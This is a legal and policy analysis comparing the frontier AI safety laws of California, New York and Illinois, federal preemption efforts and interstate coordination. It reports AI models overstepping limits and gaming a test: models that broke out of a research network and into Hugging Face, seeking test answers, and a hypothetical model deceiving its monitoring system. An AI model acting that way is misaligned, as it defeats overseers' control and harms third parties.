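The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording, although no accrediting body pushed the states towards a common text. California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *California SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but the state repealed and replaced its text in early 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

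Illinois was the last of the three states to enact its law. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### What the laws require

All three laws require the largest developers to write and publish a plan for managing the worst risks and to follow it, but none sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

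All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

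A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which has to cover the same ten topics in all three states. The topics include how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects the numerical parameters of unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from these internally used models, normally every three months.

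| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
| Published safety framework | Large developers, since 1 January 2026 | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
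| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours after a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
| Whistleblower rules | Ban on retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the Act | Ban on retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers |
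| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
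| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office can fine developers that fail to register | Attorney General; the agency can fine developers that fail to register |

The New York statute refers only to an office within the Department of Financial Services, while some commentators call the agency the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to house DIGIT in that department, so the two appear to be the same body. A law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describes a new oversight office in the department. The department also supervises New York's insurers.

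New York and Illinois require large developers to register, and California does not. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement. The statement must list the company's contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The company must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the state oversight office's costs. Illinois copied this scheme but requires renewal every year. In both states the penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day.

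The audit is the largest difference. An Illinois auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer can keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and the other requirements of that section, but does not assess the quality of the framework, so a developer with modest commitments could pass easily.

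The whistleblower rules differ mainly in their remedies. An employee who sues in California can recover attorney's fees, and once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The Illinois section has neither provision, although the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

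All three laws require every frontier developer to report serious incidents, but their civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must therefore report, but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

### How the texts came to match

New York's legislature originally passed a quite different bill. According to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, that bill covered companies that spent more than $100 million on computing, whatever their revenue, and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

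After the bill passed, Hochul negotiated with its sponsors and pushed them towards California's text. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, found that the final law often copies SB 53 directly, including most of its legislative findings. The final law dropped the ban on risky deployments and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. New York kept or added some rules of its own, including the 72-hour deadline, registration, and the new office's power to make regulations. The Act is weaker than the bill that first passed, though the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), called it "a new floor for AI safety".

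Hochul did not publicly explain the change. Phillips-Robins and Singer think SB 53's approach probably looked less vulnerable to industry opposition. As with the mutual insurers and ORSA, a legislature could expect less resistance if it used wording that the regulated companies had already come to accept.

Illinois's law also began with California's text. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York laws. An earlier bill of the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), proposed a consortium to develop a public computing cluster called ILCompute, just as California's SB 53 does for a cluster called CalCompute. The enacted Illinois law left ILCompute out.

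Where California and New York differed, Illinois usually chose the stricter rule. It took whistleblower protection from California and the 72-hour deadline, registration and higher penalties from New York, and it added the audit requirement. It did not copy New York's broad power to impose further reporting duties by regulation. The Illinois text also contains a mistake, because the clause that exempts employees' reports from public-records requests refers to Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

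Copying therefore produced similar laws in under a year, much faster than accreditation usually does. But three states are a small sample, and all three had Democratic governors. Research on NAIC models has found that legislatures tend to follow politically similar states, so the template may spread less easily to states with different politics. Copying also has no equivalent of the "substantially similar" test, so states can add whatever provisions they like, as Illinois could.

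### One incident, four offices

A hypothetical example shows what the differences mean in practice. A large developer's models have users in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, when all the duties in the table apply, its engineers discover from logs that a frontier model working on the company's own software has been deceiving the monitoring system. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a critical safety incident under all three laws, even though nobody has been hurt.

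| Recipient | Rule | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | 72 hours | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March |
| Illinois's Attorney General | 72 hours | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 21 March |

The required contents of an incident report are nearly identical across the states. Each state asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and a short plain statement of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A company can write one report and send it to all four offices.

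The reporting periods may start at different times, however. Suppose the logs justify only a reasonable belief on Monday, and the engineers confirm the deception on Friday 10 March. The report to Illinois would be due by Thursday, before the company was certain. New York's clause mentions both a determination and a reasonable belief, so the company might argue for the later date, but waiting would be risky. California counts from the discovery of the incident, and if that means Friday, the report would be due on 25 March. All three states let the company amend its report later.

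In all three states, if the engineers discovered an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority need not be one of the four offices, so the ordinary reports would probably still be due.

In practice the company would report to all three states by the earliest deadline, so California's fifteen days would matter only to a developer that New York and Illinois did not cover. If the company reported to none of them, each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum total, $3 million, is 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the revenue at which a company becomes a large developer, and a much smaller share of the biggest developers' revenue.

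The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a harder case. KQED reports that OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw during a test, moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, partly by using stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that the platform might hold the answers to the test.

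This was plainly a loss of control, but SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the incident would qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, it would not qualify if the test was designed to elicit such deception. A test of hacking ability is probably not designed for that, so the exception might not apply, but someone would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and did not just exploit a flaw.

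New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word, so the same attack in 2028 would raise the same doubt in all three states. A company that wrongly decided it had nothing to report to California would probably not report to New York or Illinois either, so three similar laws would give the public little more protection than one.

### Federal standards count, other states' laws do not

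Each law contains an interoperability clause, which lets a developer meet a state duty by complying with a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the procedure the laws share. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer may then declare that it will follow that standard. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it does so, and falling short of the standard violates state law.

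Because guidance qualifies, a state could enforce a document that a federal agency issued as non-binding. The developer would have to choose this route, and might do so to avoid following two sets of rules.

California's and New York's clauses cover only the reporting of critical safety incidents. Under New York's codified section, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer that uses the federal route must send New York a copy of each report at the same time. The developer must still publish its framework and register with the state. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe New York's clause more broadly than its text supports, as an alternative to the state's transparency standard.

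Illinois's clause can cover the whole Act, including the framework and the audit, but its conditions are harder to meet. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's incident reporting rules, must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and must require independent audits. A federal rule that required incident reports within 48 hours but no audits could meet the conditions in California and New York. On the most natural reading of Illinois's conditions, the same rule would not excuse a developer from any of the Act's requirements, including incident reporting.

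The clauses have had little to apply to so far, since Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Morrison Foerster suggests that they might still help the states in court, by making a judge less likely to find a conflict between a state law and a future federal one.

None of the three laws recognises compliance with another state's law. Their clauses on compliance with other rules name only federal documents, and each Act states that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws. Reporting an incident properly to New York is therefore no defence for a developer that forgot to report it to Illinois. The ORSA Model Act, by contrast, lets an insurer reuse a report from another state.

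The legislatures could have accepted standards other than federal ones. Another Illinois bill from February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have treated a developer as compliant with its publication rules if the developer agreed to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. But the bill's synopsis mentions no role for other states' laws.

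The lack of formal recognition causes little trouble for published documents. Officials in every state can read a framework on the company's website, and one framework can satisfy all three laws because they require the same topics. All three also allow developers to include the transparency report for a new model in a longer document, such as the technical descriptions they already publish. Recognition would matter more for confidential reports, registration and audits, where a company has to deal with each state separately or where states might demand different work.

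### Whether the remaining differences matter

Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February 2026 that the "overwhelming convergence" of the California and New York laws mattered more than their differences, and that developers were not facing the large extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) later called the three states' laws a de facto national compliance standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

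Levi and colleagues, who are also lawyers advising companies, described the same Illinois law as an addition to "an emerging patchwork". Others make the argument about AI regulation in general. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork to be costly, confusing and self-defeating, and calls for a single federal statute. On the Hoover Institution's podcast episode *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compared the prospect of fifty state regimes to the tollbooths that slowed shipping on the medieval Rhine.

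For frontier AI, the evidence so far favours the first view. A company can comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point, since no state forbids what another requires. McLaughlin's comparison to fifty tollbooths does fit the registration fees, which a developer pays separately to each state, but only New York and Illinois charge them.

The Carnegie finding also predates the Illinois law, whose audit requirement weakens it somewhat. The California and New York laws differed mostly in deadlines and paperwork. Illinois added a yearly outside audit, which will probably cost more than all the other differences together. The audit applies to every large developer that operates in Illinois, and residents of other states will be able to read the published results. If another state required an audit with a different scope or different rules on independence, companies might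 need two audits, and the patchwork argument would become much stronger.

The laws could also diverge without any new state joining. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine who is covered. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, but the statute does not require it to consider New York's or Illinois's. New York's office starts making yearly recommendations in 2028 and Illinois's agency in 2029. If California's legislature raised its threshold to 10²⁷ operations and the others did not, California's law would no longer cover the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the other two laws still would.

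Officials may also interpret the same words differently. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explains how an agency should analyse the reports it receives. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a later Carnegie report, that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. That seems likely, since California has had a year's start. But the other states' agencies have no duty to follow its interpretations and no equivalent of the NAIC's F Committee to ask for an opinion.

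### Other states' bills and the first enforcement

By February 2026 legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlapped with SB 53. Utah's is more interesting because Republicans control the state's government, so enacting it would show that the template can win support in both parties. Neither state had enacted its bill by July, when Illinois became the third state with a frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey's October 2026 survey for the American Enterprise Institute, still covers only California, New York and Illinois.

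Only SB 53 has been in force long enough for anyone to enforce it. The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could not sue for a penalty itself because only the Attorney General can do so.

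California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The suit does not appear to seek penalties under SB 53. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle still support the unfair competition claim, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices.

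The allegations nevertheless resemble breaches of SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) likewise describes a case about deceptive safety claims and danger to the public. Bonta may be using the older laws because they offer more than SB 53's fine of at most $1 million per violation; he wants a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger. He may also be using them because of the doubt over whether the attack was a reportable incident.

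The complaint also shows how little the state learned from routine reporting. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports an allegation that the company obstructed the investigation and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If most of these losses of control caused no injury, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report them.

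States without a frontier AI law have also acted. Before the Hugging Face attack, Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under product liability law, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The case concerns a mass shooting, children's safety and the collection of children's data. After the attack, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least 12 of the 15 had no frontier AI law of their own.

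## Federal preemption, federal deadlines and interstate agreements

Congress could remove the differences between the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois by passing one statute that displaces them all. Members have been trying since 2025, without success. Congress could also let the states write the laws but set them a deadline, as it has done twice in finance. States can also coordinate without Congress by enacting texts from a national commission, joining binding agreements, or working from a shared draft.

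### Attempts to preempt state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who led the effort for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. A compromise he had negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had collapsed the evening before.

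Supporters tried again that autumn to pass the moratorium through the annual defence bill, this time with President Trump's endorsement. In a letter, Senator Markey's office urged Senate Democrats to oppose the bill if it contained the moratorium, and cited objections from governors, attorneys general and state legislators across the political spectrum. Congress left the moratorium out of the bill.

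Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband programme's funding that is available for purposes other than building networks.

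An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot displace a state law by itself. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the signing. The task force still has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal law. The funding condition could work without a court ruling, but only in states that value the money more than their AI laws.

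Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was an early target. It covered AI systems that help make decisions about people, for example in hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original, and the legislature had already postponed it.

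On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. That is too broad as a general claim about agencies, since a valid federal regulation can displace state law. But a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and a court need not agree with it.

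Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found states regulating AI more, not less, and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month. Some Democrats in Congress proposed bills to protect the states. One would have denied the administration money to carry out the order, according to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025). Another, from March 2026, would have prohibited any federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). Neither bill had much chance in a Republican Congress.

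### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more serious proposal on 4 June, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Trahan was motivated partly by the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

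For three years, the draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not state laws on its use or deployment. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause could displace all three laws. Illinois's governor had not signed that state's law when the draft appeared.

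In return, the draft offered federal rules that closely follow the state ones. They would require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish a framework, and they define catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations among the other provisions. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

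The draft's penalties would be heavier than the states'. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day, or $30 million for a thirty-day breach, while a first violation in each of the three states could cost at most $3 million in total. Developers would still be regulated if the draft became law, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have let them escape regulation. The draft would replace three similar state laws with one federal law and temporarily bar states from adding to it.

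Critics objected mainly to that promise. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think its rules justified preemption.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not preempt state rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, generally applicable law or rules on the states' own purchasing.

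The word "new" might exempt the three existing laws and forbid only additions to them, or it might cover anything beyond the federal requirements. The broader reading better fits the sponsors' summary, which describes uniform national standards that avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Senators were meanwhile working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from September on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and it would override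 state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

None of this has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

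On 19 November Trahan published an explanation of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. If Congress required incident reports within 48 hours, that deadline would replace California's fifteen days and New York's 72 hours, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. Like an accreditation standard, such a floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, so it would not guarantee uniform laws. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law that is stricter on one point and looser on another counts as more protective.

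Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, says mandatory federal rules are unlikely while Trump is president, since he has repeatedly dismissed calls for them and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) says Democrats will likely hold up to 56 Senate seats, still short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan bargain. That is still true after the election, although the election changed which party has more bargaining power. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks legislation is more likely than most people expect, because a crisis could build support or Democrats could attach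 AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass.

### Should there be a single federal rule?

The economic case for preemption is that a company trains one frontier model, at great expense, serves it to the whole country, and can't easily train a separate version for Illinois. If one state regulates training or internal testing, its rule therefore applies to a product used by people in every other state, who can't vote in that state's elections. A car maker, by contrast, can fit a different exhaust system for California and sell its ordinary car elsewhere.

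National security strengthens the case because, if a foreign government steals a model's parameters or a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm does not stay in the state where the developer has its offices. Judging such risks may require classified information and specialists that a state emergency agency is unlikely to have. The Institute for Law & AI also argues that relying on older legal powers is unfair to developers, because those powers were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. It regards this reliance as a serious problem that Congress should fix soon.

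These are good arguments for a federal law, but weaker ones for displacing state law before a federal law exists, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. They also matter less while the state laws remain so similar and mostly require documents and reports. The economic argument would become much stronger if two states imposed conflicting rules on training, since a company couldn't comply with both by following the stricter one.

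Defenders of state authority point to Congress's slow record on technology. In June 2026, federal reviews of new frontier models were voluntary under an executive order Trump had just signed. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in November that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. Carson describes state legislators as a backstop during two decades in which Congress stalled on technology. A three-year bar would remove that backstop in a field that changes every few months, and Congress might take as long to fix a mistake in its statute as it took to pass it.

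States can also try out rules before Congress adopts them. The June draft supports this argument, because its revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk match those in California's law, and its provision for independent verification resembles Illinois's audits. But Congress has so far borrowed wording without learning much about what works. Only California's law is in force, and it has been for less than a year. Because the three states copy one another, their laws are closer to one experiment than three. The Illinois audits are the best candidate for a real test. If Congress passed the June draft at the start of 2027, its three-year bar would last until 2030 and cancel the first two years of those audits, although the federal requirement might produce similar evidence.

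### The dormant Commerce Clause

Opponents of state AI laws can also argue that the laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that state laws are limited even where Congress has not legislated. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, and a court may strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The 2025 executive order directs the task force to use this argument.

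For frontier AI, the argument is that a state regulates conduct outside its borders when it regulates how a company trains and tests its models. For example, a developer in Texas that writes a safety framework to comply with Illinois law has changed how it works in Texas.

The best reply is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, including pigs raised in other states. California buys a great deal of pork and produces hardly any, so farmers in other states bore nearly all the cost of compliance. The Court upheld the law. No justice accepted the producers' theory that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

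The frontier laws look easier to defend than the pork law. They treat developers alike wherever they are based, and several of the largest are in California, so California is hardly shifting the cost to outsiders. Writing reports also costs less than rebuilding barns. But the justices in *Ross* disagreed about how, and even whether, courts should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. A state law that dictated how developers train a model, or forbade its release, would be more vulnerable to challenge than one that requires them to publish a plan. New York's original bill, which banned risky deployments, might have been harder to defend in court than the version the state enacted.

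State insurance laws do not face this risk, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act permits them even where the dormant Commerce Clause might otherwise forbid them. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. As of late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

### Laws by a deadline

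Congress can get states to pass similar laws by setting minimum requirements and a deadline, with a federal scheme to take over if the states miss it. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a law, but Congress may let states choose between regulating to a federal standard and having federal regulation replace their own. States adopted the 2019 reinsurance revisions partly under this kind of pressure.

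The first of two examples concerns insurance agents. In the 1990s an agent who sold policies in twenty states needed twenty licences, often with different forms, tests and fees. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial services signed on 12 November 1999, gave the states three years to fix this. A majority of jurisdictions (29, counting the territories) had to adopt either uniform licensing laws or reciprocal ones, under which a state licenses agents from other states if they are licensed at home. Otherwise the Act would create a National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers (NARAB), whose members could sell across the country without meeting each state's separate licensing conditions.

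The NAIC responded in 2000 with a model law on licensing agents, and by the autumn of 2002 it had certified 35 states as reciprocal, enough to prevent NARAB from being created. The Act let the NAIC itself decide whether the states had met the test, subject to court review, although its members stood to lose authority if the states failed.

The result was far from uniform. Most of the remaining states qualified over the next few years, but California and Florida, two of the largest insurance markets, still had not by 2009. Agents' associations went back to Congress, which in January 2015 passed a law establishing NARAB, this time with no way for the states to prevent it.

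The second example, which came out of the mortgage crisis, is the licensing of mortgage originators, who take borrowers' applications and negotiate loans. Before 2008 some states licensed originators strictly and others barely did, so someone barred for fraud in one state could start again in another. State regulators launched a shared licensing database in January 2008 with seven states. The Secure and Fair Enforcement for Mortgage Licensing Act (SAFE Act) became federal law on 30 July 2008 and required every state to join the database.

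The SAFE Act also set minimum conditions for a licence, including a criminal background check, at least 20 hours of education, and a score of at least 75 per cent on a written test. States had one year to pass a law that met the minimum, or two if their legislature met only every second year. The federal housing department could extend the deadline for a state that was making a good-faith effort. If a state failed, the department would set up a licensing system for originators there. Two associations of state regulators wrote a model law, which the department approved. Nearly every state had acted by the end of 2009, and eventually all fifty did.

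The 1999 Act set a collective test while the SAFE Act applied to each state separately, which probably explains much of the gap between 35 states and fifty. Under the 1999 Act, California could refuse and lose nothing once 29 jurisdictions had complied, and before that point any one legislature could hope that others would make up the number. Under the SAFE Act, the federal government would take over in any state that failed to act, whatever the others had done. Accreditation resembles the SAFE Act in that each state faces the consequences of its own refusal.

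The two cases are not fully comparable, because the mortgage law came during a collapse in house prices, when few legislators wanted to defend loose licensing, while agent licensing in 1999 was a matter of convenience for the industry. But both show that a federal deadline can get dozens of legislatures to act within three years, faster than the NAIC usually turns a model law into a binding accreditation standard.

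### The Uniform Law Commission

States have been trying to agree on common statutes without federal pressure since 1892, when they founded the body now called the Uniform Law Commission. Each state appoints commissioners, who must be lawyers. They include judges, professors and some legislators. The commissioners draft a text over several years, vote on it by state, and then recommend it to their state legislatures. The Commission can't penalise a legislature that declines to adopt it.

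Its great success is the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, bank deposits, loans secured on business property and similar dealings. The Commission wrote it with the American Law Institute, a private society of lawyers and scholars, and published a complete text in 1952. Pennsylvania enacted it in 1953. New York commissioned a long study that found the text unsatisfactory, and New York and most other states enacted it only after the drafters revised it. By 1968 every state except Louisiana had enacted the Code, and Louisiana later adopted most of it apart from the article on sales.

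So voluntary uniformity is possible, but it took about fifteen years and had the support of banks and merchants, who wanted cheques and loan agreements to have the same legal effect in every state. That demand still helps, as it did when the Commission approved a rewritten article on secured loans in 1998, with a common start date of 1 July 2001. All fifty states had it in force by January 2002.

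The Commission has much less success when the affected interests disagree. In 1999 it approved a uniform law on software licences, which consumer groups, libraries and many business customers thought favoured software companies. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, and several other states passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that relied on it. No state enacted the amendments to the Code's article on sales that the drafters approved in 2003, and the Commission withdrew them in 2011. Uniform laws are an awkward way to regulate frontier AI, because fifty legislatures must vote separately on every amendment and the legal thresholds may need changing every year or two.

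### Interstate compacts

A compact is a contract between states, and each state joins by passing the same statute. A member can't change the terms on its own, though it can usually leave by repealing the statute. The Constitution requires states to get Congress's consent for agreements with each other, but the Supreme Court has read this to cover only agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. Many compacts operate without Congress's consent.

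The closest model for a regulatory compact comes from the NAIC. Life insurers used to submit each new policy form to every state where they wanted to sell it. The NAIC drafted the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact in 2002 to replace these filings with one. Under the compact, a commission with one member from each participating state writes uniform standards for life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care policies. An insurer whose product meets the standards can sell it in every member state after a single approval.

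The commission could not start work until either 26 states or states with 40 per cent of the premiums had joined. It reached that point in 2006 and began accepting products the next year. By the early 2020s more than forty states were members, but California, Florida and New York were not. A state that stays out keeps its own rules, and the only drawback is that insurers have to file there separately. This matters little to a large state, because insurers will file separately to sell in its market.

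Rules are easier to change under a compact than under uniform laws, because the commission can adopt or amend a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard then applies in every member state that does not opt out. This raises the same difficulty as the NAIC's self-updating manuals, and a court has ruled on it in the case of a compact. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Supreme Court of Colorado considered a life policy that excluded death by suicide in the first two years. The compact's standard allowed this, but a Colorado statute limited the exclusion to one year. The court held that the legislature could not give an interstate commission power to override the state's statutes.

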